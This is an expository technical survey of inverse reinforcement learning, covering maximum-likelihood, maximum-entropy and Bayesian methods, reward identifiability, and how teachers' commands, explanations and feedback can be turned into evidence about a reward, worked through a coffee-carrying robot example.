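# Learning a reward from demonstrations and explanations: maximum-likelihood methods and what they assume about the teacher

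## What a demonstration leaves open and an explanation can add

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods by which a machine, the learner, observes what a person, the teacher, does and infers what that person wants. The learner represents those wants as a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, and searches for one under which the teacher's behaviour makes sense. The motive is mostly practical, because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Vroman's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a garage. To program it directly, someone would have to put a number on effort, inhaled dust and clean floor in every situation that might come up. A person who cleans garages well already makes those trade-offs, so the robot can infer them by watching.

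Behaviour seldom determines the reward uniquely. A teacher who walks the long way round a room may be avoiding any of several things in it, and a learner that guesses the wrong one will behave badly in the next room. A brief explanation from the teacher could identify the right one, if the learner can treat the explanation as evidence. Treating it as evidence requires assumptions about how people explain themselves.

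### The formal setting

Researchers state the problem using a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. Its states are the situations that can arise, and its actions are what the agent can do in them. In Vroman's driving example, a state records the car's speed, fuel and lane and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions include steering left and changing speed. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, steering left always puts the car in the next lane on a clear road but sometimes fails to on ice. The reward is a number for each state, or for each action in a state, and a negative reward is a penalty. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

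A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. When an agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it passes through, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given the reward, while IRL is used to infer the reward from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the teacher doing the task.

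With no restriction on the reward the learner would need a separate number for every state, so much of the work in this field assumes that the reward depends on a short list of features. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as distance to a laptop. In the simplest and commonest version the return is a weighted sum,

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ),

where τ is a trajectory, φᵢ(τ) is the total amount of feature i along it, and the weight θᵢ says how much the teacher likes or dislikes that feature. Learning the reward then means learning θ. The list itself has to come from somewhere else, in the past from a designer and lately often from a language model. If the list omits something the teacher cares about, no amount of fitting will give it a weight.

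### A robot, a laptop and a rug

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a room and can take one of two routes. The straight route takes 2 steps, passes a laptop and crosses a rug. The detour takes 4 steps and avoids both. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. The learner is given this information, but not how the laptop and the rug affect the teacher's reward, and it considers four candidate rewards.

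| Candidate reward | Cost of passing the laptop | Cost of crossing the rug | Return, straight route | Return, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Rug | 0 | 4 | −6 | −4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The teacher demonstrates the task three times, takes the detour every time, and says: "I went round because of the laptop."

Suppose first that the learner has no microphone. The detour adds two steps, so a sensible teacher must be avoiding a total penalty of more than 2. Under Laptop the teacher avoids a penalty of 4 at the laptop, under Rug a penalty of 4 at the rug, and under Both a penalty of 2 at each. The total is 4 in all three cases because any route on this floor plan that avoids one object also avoids the other. The detour is evidence only against Neither, under which the teacher walks two extra steps for nothing. The second and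 third detours add to that evidence, since people are less likely to make a silly choice three times in a row than once, but no number of detours would help the learner distinguish between Laptop, Rug and Both.

If passing the laptop lowers the return by a and crossing the rug lowers it by b, the straight route has a return of −2 − a − b and the detour has a return of −4. The detour is therefore better whenever a + b is greater than 2, however that sum is divided between a and b. So the candidates in the table are only a few of infinitely many. For example, a teacher who strongly dislikes passing the laptop (a = 5) and somewhat likes crossing the rug (b = −1) would give both routes the same returns as the first three candidates do.

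### Which ambiguities matter

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every trajectory a return of zero and so makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic is the designer's choice and adds no information about the teacher.

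*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the stock example of a constant reward, such as zero, misleads readers into thinking that no reward is ever identifiable, when the example depends on the model of the agent. It fails in the maximum-entropy framework, where agents spread their choices over the options and favour the better ones. Under a zero reward, such an agent chooses at random. In the coffee task it would take the detour about half the time, so three detours in a row would happen about one time in eight. A learner that allows for noisy teachers can therefore give the zero reward a lower likelihood. Laptop, Rug and Both still have equal likelihoods, because their returns are identical and the noise depends only on returns.

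Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the extent of this kind of ambiguity for several types of data. If two rewards induce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Often the difference doesn't matter. Doubling every cost in the table changes no decision. Potential shaping doesn't change any either. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state (set to zero at states where the task ends). With no discounting, the additions along a route sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, which is the same for both routes.

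For telling the harmless cases from the rest, Skalse and colleagues offer a test. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data the learner sees, and let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the learner will eventually compute from it, such as a policy. If R* is the true reward and R′ is any reward that fits the data equally well, the ambiguity is harmless when

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

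In the coffee task, f gives the best route across this room. If the robot will only ever cross this room, g is the same function as f, and the learner can pick any of the three surviving candidates. If somebody rolls up the rug, the choice of candidate matters. Under Laptop, the straight route still returns −6 and the detour is still better. Under Rug, the straight route returns −2 and the robot should go straight past the laptop. Under Both, the two routes tie at −4. A learner that had settled on Rug would therefore carry coffee past the laptop even if the teacher minded only the laptop.

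A demonstration in that second room would also have exposed the difference, and Skalse and colleagues point to earlier work in which behaviour from several tasks together left less ambiguity than behaviour from one. Explanations are still useful, largely because demonstrations are expensive and hard to collect in enough variety, as Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) observe in *Masked IRL*. In their task, a robot arm hands a mug to a person near a laptop. One recorded motion could mean that the teacher wants the arm near the person, away from the laptop, or both, or simply likes curved paths. Each of their simulated teachers favours, avoids or ignores each of five features, so even five features give 242 distinct preferences.

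More demonstrations also do not help when the teacher was not paying attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup over a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not have mattered to the person, or it may have mattered but the person had no attention to spare for it. A learner cannot tell which from the motions alone, and standard methods treat the variation as evidence that the feature has little weight.

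### What a teacher can say

People who teach robots say several kinds of things, and researchers use overlapping names for them. The coffee room example shows the differences most clearly.

An instruction such as "Take the long way" specifies what to do. Vroman used maximum-likelihood IRL to train an agent on such instructions, each paired with demonstrations of the task it named, such as going to the green room. In the coffee task, "Take the long way" doesn't help identify the reward, because Laptop, Rug and Both all favor the long way. An instruction can help more when it names a feature, as "Stay away from the laptop" does. Hwang and colleagues use such commands to infer which parts of the scene matter, but they note that real commands often leave out the object. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person.

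"That was better than going straight" is evaluative feedback, in which the teacher grades or compares behaviour. Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but Hwang and colleagues point out that each one carries at most one bit of information about the reward. This one carries less than that about which of the three surviving candidates is right, because all three rank the two routes in the same order and the learner could have predicted the teacher's verdict under any of them.

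A correction responds to something the robot has already done. The teacher pushes the arm aside or says what should change, and the learner has to interpret the correction in light of that behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", which conveys both what matters (avoiding the laptop) and why (preventing damage). The sentence is phrased as a prohibition but also gives a reason, so it fits more than one category, because the categories describe what a statement contributes.

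"I went round because of the laptop" is an explanation. It orders nothing and grades nothing. It asserts a connection between one feature of the situation and the choice the teacher made, and it implies that without the laptop the case for going round would have been weaker. None of the other kinds has to claim this. An instruction can be perfectly clear while its reason stays hidden, and so can a grade. One way to make the claim precise is to spell out the comparison inside it, as Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, did in a pilot study. (In much of the literature "explanation" means something a machine tells a person. The robot of Merker and colleagues, for instance, explains which features it is unsure about. The explanations at issue here come from the teacher.)

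If the teacher is sincere and knows their own reasons, the sentence rules out Rug, since the laptop carries no penalty under Rug. It rules out Neither for the same reason, though the detours had already made Neither unlikely. The choice between Laptop and Both is less clear. Under Both, the detour avoids a penalty of 2 for the laptop but adds a penalty of 2 for the extra steps, so the laptop alone would not have justified it and the rug had to contribute. A teacher with that reward who mentions only the laptop has given half the reason, which people often do without being dishonest. Whether the learner should now favour Laptop over Both, and by how much, depends on how often such a teacher would leave out the rug, which can't be determined from the sentence or the detours.

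Vroman traces the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to a 1998 paper by Russell. In 2011, she and three co-authors published the research behind her maximum-likelihood method, which chooses the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Tulli and colleagues cite earlier attempts to teach agents through explanations, including one from 2017. Two projects in 2020 paired explanations with demonstrations. One was a pilot study by Tulli and colleagues, in which both teacher and learner were programs. The other was *Learning Web-based Procedures by Reasoning over Explanations and Demonstrations in Context* (Srivastava, Polozov and colleagues, 2020), in which a person explains a task on the web and demonstrates it once.

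Methods of this type need a likelihood, the probability that the teacher would have produced this data if a given reward were the true one. For demonstrations, the likelihood usually describes someone who is trying to do the task well and mostly succeeds. This assumption can be wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns designers to expect users to depart from expert behaviour on purpose, because a slightly odd demonstration can communicate the goal better than a perfect one. For explanations, the likelihood has to include assumptions about whether the teacher knows why they acted as they did, whether they list every reason or only the first that comes to mind, and whether they mean by "laptop" what the robot's sensors measure. A formula will return an answer even if its assumptions don't fit the teacher, so the reader has to ask what each formula requires to be true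 of the teacher.

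## Fitting a reward to demonstrations by maximum likelihood

To compare candidate rewards against the three detours, the learner needs a rule that turns each reward into probabilities of what the teacher will do. A rule under which the teacher always takes the best route is too brittle, because a single slip would give the true reward a probability of zero. Most work in the field uses a Boltzmann-rational teacher instead. Faced with options worth v₁, v₂ and so on, this teacher picks option i with probability

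P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / (exp(βv₁) + exp(βv₂) + …).

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the teacher picks the best option. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the teacher comes close to choosing the best option every time.

In the coffee room, the options are the two routes and their values are the returns. We set β = 1. Under Laptop, the detour returns −4 and the straight route −6, so the teacher takes the detour with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881. Rug and Both give the same returns as Laptop, so the probability is the same. Under Neither, the straight route returns −2, and the probability of a detour drops to 0.119. If the teacher's slips are independent, the likelihood of several detours is the product of their probabilities.

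| Candidate reward | One detour | Three detours | Ten detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.281 |
| Rug | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.281 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.281 |
| Neither | 0.119 | 0.0017 | 0.0000000006 |

Maximum likelihood selects the reward with the highest number in the relevant column, but here three rewards tie. Three detours favour each of them over Neither by about 400 to 1, and ten detours by nearly 500 million to 1. The odds between Laptop and Rug stay at 1 to 1 however many detours the teacher takes.

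The evidence against Neither depends on β as well as on the detours. After three detours, the odds against it are e⁶ᵝ, which is 403 at β = 1 but only 1.8 at β = 0.1. A learner that assumes a low β treats the teacher as very careless, so it can hardly rule out any reward.

### The MLIRL procedure

Most tasks have far too many trajectories to list in a table. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL) applies the Boltzmann rule to each action instead of to whole trajectories. Babeş, Marivate, Subramanian and Littman published the method in 2011, and Vroman set it out in full in her thesis. The learner has the MDP without its reward, a feature vector φ(s, a) for each action a in each state s, a set of demonstrations, and a value for β. It starts from random weights θ and repeats five steps.

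1. Compute the reward of every action in every state: r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a).
2. Plan. Let Q(s, a) be the return the teacher can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the return from s before choosing. Then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, and V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a). The learner starts from a rough guess and applies these equations in repeated sweeps (soft value iteration), updating the policy in step 3 as it goes.
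3. Turn values into a policy by the Boltzmann rule: π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)), where b runs over the actions available in s.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, L(θ) = Σ log π(a | s), summing over every state and action in them.
5. Move the weights uphill: θ ← θ + α∇L(θ), where α is a step size and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest.

A full likelihood would also include the chance of each next state. Those chances don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. What remains, for each demonstrated action and each weight θₖ, is

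∂ log π(a | s)/∂θₖ = β [∂Q(s, a)/∂θₖ − Σ_b π(b | s) ∂Q(s, b)/∂θₖ].

The bracket compares the action the teacher took with the average action under the current policy. If the teacher's action leads to more of a feature than average, that feature's weight usually rises. The learner computes the derivatives of Q in the same sweeps as Q, using ∂Q(s, a)/∂θₖ = φₖ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) ∂V(s′)/∂θₖ.

Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a). Vroman replaces the maximum with an average so that the likelihood has a derivative everywhere. She leaves open whether the sweeps always converge when the task has no end, but a finite number of sweeps worked well in her experiments.

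In the coffee room, step 5 does something odd. Let the learner adjust the laptop cost a and the rug cost b freely, with the cost of a step known to be 1. The log-likelihood of three detours is

L = −3 log(1 + exp(−β(a + b − 2))),

which depends only on the sum a + b. Every gradient step therefore adds the same amount to a and to b, and the difference between them stays wherever the random starting weights put it. A learner that happened to start with a above b will finish by blaming the laptop more than the rug, and nothing in the data supports that. It also has no natural place to finish. Since the teacher never once went straight, a larger total penalty always fits a little better, and the weights climb until the learner runs out of iterations. One straight walk among four trips would stop them, at a + b ≈ 3.1 for β = 1.

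With more varied states, the method recovers sensible rewards. Vroman gave it a single demonstration on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, a shortest path to the goal that stayed dry. MLIRL gave the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than plain ground, because those weights make the dry path more likely than equally short wet ones. She also compared seven algorithms on a 16 × 16 grid, where MLIRL and policy matching earned the most reward with enough demonstrations. The comparison was slightly uneven because she ran maximum causal entropy IRL for 100 iterations and the others for 1,000. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compares a close variant of MLIRL with two other methods on grid worlds and a sailing simulator, and reports that the variant did best on every problem. All of these experiments used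 small simulated tasks with programs as teachers.

### Maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, arrives at nearly the same place from a different start. The learner looks for a policy that collects, on average, the same features as the demonstrations. Many policies do, so it takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches. The weights θ enter as the prices that enforce the match. If every action has a certain outcome, the result is a Boltzmann rule over whole trajectories,

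P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. The gradient of the log-likelihood is simple:

∇L = (average features in the demonstrations) − (average features under the current policy).

In the coffee room under Laptop, the teacher never passes the laptop, but the model predicts an average of 0.119 passes per trip, so the learner raises the laptop's cost. It raises the rug's cost by the same amount for the same reason.

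Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for linear rewards this feature matching and maximum likelihood are the same calculation. Maximum-entropy IRL differs from MLIRL in the planning step, where it uses V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) in place of the average. If a state offers two actions, each worth v, the average is v and the log-sum-exp is v + 0.69, so the maximum-entropy teacher favours states with more ways to continue. If the detour forks around a chair, with both forks equally long, there are two detours in the maximum-entropy model and their joint probability rises from 0.881 to 0.937, while in MLIRL it stays at 0.881. Without the fork, the two models agree because the room contains only one decision.

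With the log-sum-exp, the sweeps always converge to a unique answer when γ is below 1, a guarantee that Vroman's average lacks. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves this by showing that each sweep shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least the factor γ.

Multiplying the trajectory formula by the transition probabilities can make the modelled agent risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long, safe path or a shortcut that may end badly. A lucky trip down the shortcut can still have a high probability under the resulting model because its return is high. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this by making each choice depend only on what the agent knows at that moment.

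Economists used the same choice rule decades earlier, in models of dynamic discrete choice, but they explain the randomness differently. In their models, each option carries a bonus or penalty that only the agent sees, and the agent always picks the best option with that included. Kang proves that this account and the one based on mistakes predict exactly the same behaviour when the noise is on the same scale, so no set of demonstrations could tell them apart. The teacher's explanations could, since a teacher who went straight because someone was blocking the other corridor could say so, while a teacher who slipped would have no reason to give.

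Bayesian IRL, from Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, keeps a Boltzmann likelihood and changes what the learner does with it. Instead of one best reward the learner computes a posterior, a probability for every reward given the demonstrations D:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) P(θ),

where P(θ) is the prior, the learner's belief before it saw anything. If the four coffee-room candidates start with equal priors, three detours leave Laptop, Rug and Both at 0.333 each and Neither at 0.0008. The learner can see that it has a three-way tie, which a single best estimate hides. If the prior had said that people protect laptops twice as often as rugs, the posterior would say so too, and by the same ratio. The price is computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple settings, such as small tasks with a countable list of states, while maximum-entropy methods had reached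 simulated robots with continuous movement.

### The scale of the reward and the noise of the teacher

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q by c. If β is also divided by c, βQ stays the same, and so does every probability in the likelihood. Demonstrations therefore give information only about the product of β and θ, not about either factor alone. They cannot distinguish a careless teacher with strong preferences from a careful one with mild preferences if that product is the same. For example, halving every reward in the coffee room, including the penalty for each step, reduces the gap between the routes under Laptop from 2 to 1. Doubling β to 2 then keeps the probability of the detour at 0.881.

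The learner in the example knows that each step has a penalty of 1, which fixes the units, but it still can't estimate β separately in this room because the probability of a detour depends only on β(a + b − 2). A total penalty a + b of 4 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as 3 with β = 2 or 6 with β = 0.5. To estimate β separately, the learner would need to watch a choice in which it already knows every penalty, such as one between a short and a long route through an empty room.

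Researchers settle this by convention. Vroman fixed β at 0.75 in her grid experiments, Kang set the scale of the noise to 1, and Ratia and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a quantity needs no convention if it is the same under every reward that fits the choices. In the coffee room, β(a + b − 2) is such a quantity, but a alone is not.

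The convention is harmless for planning because doubling every reward doesn't change any decision. It matters when the learner also estimates θ from a second kind of evidence with its own noise. If β is too high, the learner treats each demonstration as stronger evidence than it is, and explanations get too little weight in comparison.

### The cost of planning inside a loop

MLIRL must plan again from scratch each time it changes the weights. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give the computation for one planning sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, since a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states. Replanning a thousand times was easy on Vroman's 256-cell grid, but it would be difficult for a robot arm with several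 joints.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) removes the inner loop. It treats the problem as two nested optimisations, where the outer one fits the reward and the inner one finds the best policy for that reward plus an entropy bonus. In each round the learner evaluates its current policy and improves it once, by setting π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), rather than solving the inner problem fully. It then takes one trajectory from the teacher, generates one from its own policy, and moves θ along the difference between their reward gradients, which for a linear reward is the difference between their features. The reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best one for the current reward, so the step size shrinks as the planned number of rounds K grows.

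Under this scheme, both the gap between the current policy and the properly optimised one and the squared gradient of the likelihood fall, on average, in proportion to 1/√K. This guarantees a stationary point, where small changes to θ no longer help. If the reward is linear in the features, the log-likelihood is concave, so the stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a reward learned from one demonstration by a simulated walking robot could train a second robot with different dynamics. The second robot scored 188, compared with 156 using the next best method and 320 using the true reward.

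The proof requires an accurate evaluation of the policy in every round, but in practice the learner has only a rough one, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a group that includes all four of the 2022 authors, point out in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. Their own algorithm makes a single rough update per round and still converges when a neural network represents the reward, but the bound is much weaker. Under this bound, halving the error can take 256 times as many steps, compared with 4 times as many under the 2022 bound. The result also holds only as the network becomes very wide, and the reward networks in their experiments had two layers of 64 units. The algorithm still did well in those experiments, coming close to the expert's score on two of four simulated robots after one demonstration.

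Both results concern maximising the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in likelihood between the learned reward and the true one, although they describe their algorithm as recovering the true reward. In the coffee room, Rug and Laptop have the same likelihood, so faster optimisation would not help the learner choose between them.

Scale is less of an obstacle than it was. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent, in what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. But one of the problems they list as common to both fields is that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

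### What has to be true of the demonstrator

The features must include what the teacher cares about, in a form the reward can use. Vroman built a small task in which the expert wanted states that were both red and striped. In this task, no weighted sum of "red" and "striped" makes the right first move the best one, and MLIRL did worse than an agent acting at random. Replacing the weighted sum with a decision tree solved the problem even with little data.

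The learner must also know how the world works, and the teacher must share that understanding. A teacher who wrongly thinks the door at the end of the straight route is locked will take the detour even under Neither. The likelihood doesn't account for that mistaken belief, so the learner infers a penalty on the laptop or the rug instead.

Adding up log-probabilities across demonstrations assumes that the same reward applies to all of them. If the teacher avoided the laptop on two trips and a wet rug on the third, a single θ has to average over both motives. Vroman handles mixed motives by clustering, alternating between estimating which trajectories share a motive and fitting a reward to each group. The sum also assumes that the teacher makes each choice independently. If a person takes the second and third detours out of habit, the three detours provide closer to one detour's worth of evidence,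 and the 403-to-1 odds against Neither are too high.

The Boltzmann model also assumes that teachers make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. At β = 1, a teacher with two options picks the worse one 38 per cent of the time when its reward is lower by 0.5, 12 per cent when it is lower by 2, and under 2 per cent when it is lower by 4. Some human errors follow this pattern, but the person absorbed in keeping a cup upright makes errors that depend on attention as well as on lost reward. One repair, discussed in a later section, is to give each feature its own β.

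Finally, this likelihood assumes that the teacher is doing the task for its own sake. Modelling a teacher who exaggerates a detour to communicate something to the learner requires a different likelihood.

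## Turning the teacher's words into a claim about the reward

The Boltzmann rule uses a detour's return to compute its probability under each candidate reward, so the rule doesn't apply directly to a sentence such as "I went round because of the laptop", which has no return. The learner's model contains only states, actions, features and weights. To compute how probable the sentence is under Rug, the learner first needs to map its words to features, actions or rewards in that model, a step researchers call grounding.

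Grounding this sentence takes three decisions. The first is which feature "laptop" refers to, presumably the one with cost a. The second is which behaviour "went round" refers to, which could be the last detour or all three. The third is how to turn "because of" into an assertion that is more probable under some rewards than under others. Early work avoided the third decision by using commands, which name the task directly.

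### Learning word meanings from demonstrations

In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012) aimed to learn word meanings without a dictionary. They trained on pairs of a sentence and a trajectory, such as "Push the star to the green room" and a recording of an agent doing so. The test domain, Cleanup World, is a simulated grid of coloured rooms where the agent can push toys through doorways. Its features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular toy is in a particular room.

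They designed a system with three components. A semantic parser turns the sentence into a logical form, IRL finds the features that best explain the trajectory, and a third component generalises from "toy 1 is in room 1" to "a star is in a green room". In a scenario meant only to illustrate the design, IRL gives a weight of 1.91 to the toy being in the room, 1.12 to the agent touching the toy and 0.80 to the agent being in the room, and the system keeps the feature with the largest weight. The group had not finished building the system, and the results they report come from a much simpler version called Model 0.

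Model 0 assumes that one hidden reward generates both the trajectory and the sentence in each pair. It generates the trajectory by the Boltzmann rule and the sentence by drawing words independently, each with its own probability under that reward. The learner knows neither the word probabilities nor which reward generated which pair, so it estimates both by expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to maximise a likelihood when some of the data are missing. EM starts from random word probabilities and alternates between two steps.

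1. **E-step.** For each pair i, with sentence Sᵢ and trajectory Tᵢ, compute the probability that reward Rⱼ produced it: zⱼᵢ ∝ P(Rⱼ) × P(Tᵢ | Rⱼ) × Π P(w | Rⱼ), where the product runs over the words w in the sentence.
2. **M-step.** Re-estimate P(w | Rⱼ) as the share of word w among all the words credited to Rⱼ, where each sentence counts in proportion to zⱼᵢ. A small constant keeps unseen words from getting a probability of zero.

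If the learner doesn't know the rewards either, it can run IRL in the M-step to refit each reward to the trajectories assigned to it, as Vroman does when clustering demonstrations by motive.

A variation on the coffee task, with two rooms, shows how the alternation works. In the first room, the straight route passes a laptop but no rug, and in the second it crosses a rug but passes no laptop. The teacher takes the detour once in each room, saying "Careful, laptop!" in the first and "Careful, rug!" in the second. The learner considers only the rewards Laptop and Rug, gives them equal priors, and starts with every word equally likely under both.

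| Round | Probability that Laptop produced the laptop-room pair | Probability of the word "laptop" under Laptop | Probability of the word "laptop" under Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.491 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

In round 1 the words carry no information, so the 0.881 comes entirely from the detour. The M-step then attributes "laptop" mostly to the Laptop reward, so in round 2 both the word and the detour are evidence for that reward. "Careful" settles at 0.5 under both rewards, so it never favours either.

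This would have failed if the teacher had given both demonstrations in the original coffee room. The detour there is equally probable under Laptop and Rug, so the data would fit equally well with the word "laptop" attached to either reward, and the random start would determine which word went with which reward. Words can help the learner choose between two rewards only if it has already seen those words with behaviour that is more probable under one reward than the other.

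In the published test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried Model 0 on only six sentences, three for taking a star to the green room and three for going to the green room. They used MLIRL to find a reward for each task, then EM to match sentences to rewards. Given the new command "Go to green room", the trained agent computed a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the going reward and 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ under the star reward, and went to the room. Given "Go with the star to green", it again computed a higher probability under the going reward, by about 25 to 1, and left the star behind. The word "go" outweighed "star", and Model 0 cannot correct for this because it ignores how words combine.

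The sentences were also cleaner than ordinary speech. Vroman reports that about a third of the instructions her group collected from online workers were badly malformed or inappropriate. For the experiment, the group built sentences by hand from the rest, keeping only the last verb in each and cutting anything irrelevant.

### From word counts to translation

MacGlashan and others from that group replaced the word counts with machine translation. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) still uses commands paired with demonstrations as training data. A related paper, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues), describes this kind of model in detail. The model starts with a lifted task, which is a reward template with blanks, such as "1 if object ?o is in room ?r, otherwise 0".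 A grounded task fills the blanks with particular objects in the scene. Binding constraints describe those objects, for example that ?o is yellow and ?r is red. The model writes the template and constraints as a string of symbols, then uses IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s, to compute the probability of the English command given that string.

To interpret a command e in a scene s, the learner adds up every way in which a grounded task t could have led to it:

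P(t | e, s) ∝ Σₗ P(l | s) P(t | s, l) Σ_c P(c | s, l, t) P(e | l, c),

where l is the template and c the constraints. EM trains the translation model on every possible symbol string for each command, weighted by how well the string fits both the command and the behaviour that went with it.

The blanks matter when the scene changes. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that has tied "the blue room" to room 1, so it carries the block to the wrong room if the blue and green rooms swap places. A learner that has tied the phrase to "whichever room is blue" avoids this mistake. Similarly, in the coffee task, "laptop" should refer to any laptop, not to whatever stands beside the straight route.

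The 2015 system carried out commands in new environments and transferred to a robot with a different set of actions. The version trained by reward and punishment had only one trainer, who was one of its designers. It interpreted four of its seven training commands correctly without needing feedback, though the designers attributed one of those four to luck. Arumugam and colleagues later found that their neural networks inferred the intended reward more accurately than IBM Model 2 did. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network to turn a command and camera-like images into a reward, which transferred to new tasks and surroundings where a directly learned policy did poorly.

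All of these data were commands rather than explanations. Model 0 multiplies P(T | R) by P(S | R), which assumes that the sentence S doesn't depend on the trajectory T once the reward R is fixed. That is reasonable for "Go to the green room", which means the same whatever the agent then does. But a teacher who had just gone straight couldn't truthfully say "I went round because of the laptop", and Model 0 would give that sentence the same probability whichever route the teacher took. An explanation needs a likelihood of the form P(S | R, T), so that the probability of the sentence also depends on what the teacher did.

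### Sentiment as evidence about reward

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let teachers say whatever they liked about behaviour they had just watched. Their method reduces each utterance to two things. One is a sentiment ζ, a number for how positive the words are, and the other is a vector f of the features the words are about. The learner then assumes

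ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₖwₖ + noise,

where w is the teacher's reward weights and the noise follows a normal distribution. This is linear regression, with feelings about features in place of measurements. The learner starts with a normal prior over w and updates it after every utterance.

The learner fills in f according to the form of the feedback. "Good job" is evaluative, so f counts the features of what the learner just did. "Top left would have been better" is imperative, so f counts the features of the actions it refers to. "I think yellow is bad" is descriptive, so f marks the feature it names. These are choices about which behaviour, if any, the words refer to, and they change what the learner can infer.

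Suppose the robot takes the straight route and hears "Not a good move", which the method scored at −10 in the original study. The robot passed the laptop and crossed the rug, so f assigns one half to each. With the prior and noise levels Sumers and colleagues used, the learner's best estimate becomes −9.6 for both features, and it still can't tell which one the teacher minds. If the teacher instead says "The laptop is bad" and the words score −16, as "I think yellow is bad" did, the laptop's estimate becomes −15.7 and the rug's doesn't change. That one sentence also reduces the standard deviation of the laptop's weight from 5 to 0.7. This is a lot of confidence to place in a word like "bad", since people differ in how strongly they word their opinions.

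Sumers and colleagues studied how people teach by putting 208 participants in pairs. In each pair, a learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher, who could see the values, watched and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive in 34 per cent and imperative in 6 per cent. Teachers tended to start by describing which shapes were valuable and to move to simple praise as the learner improved.

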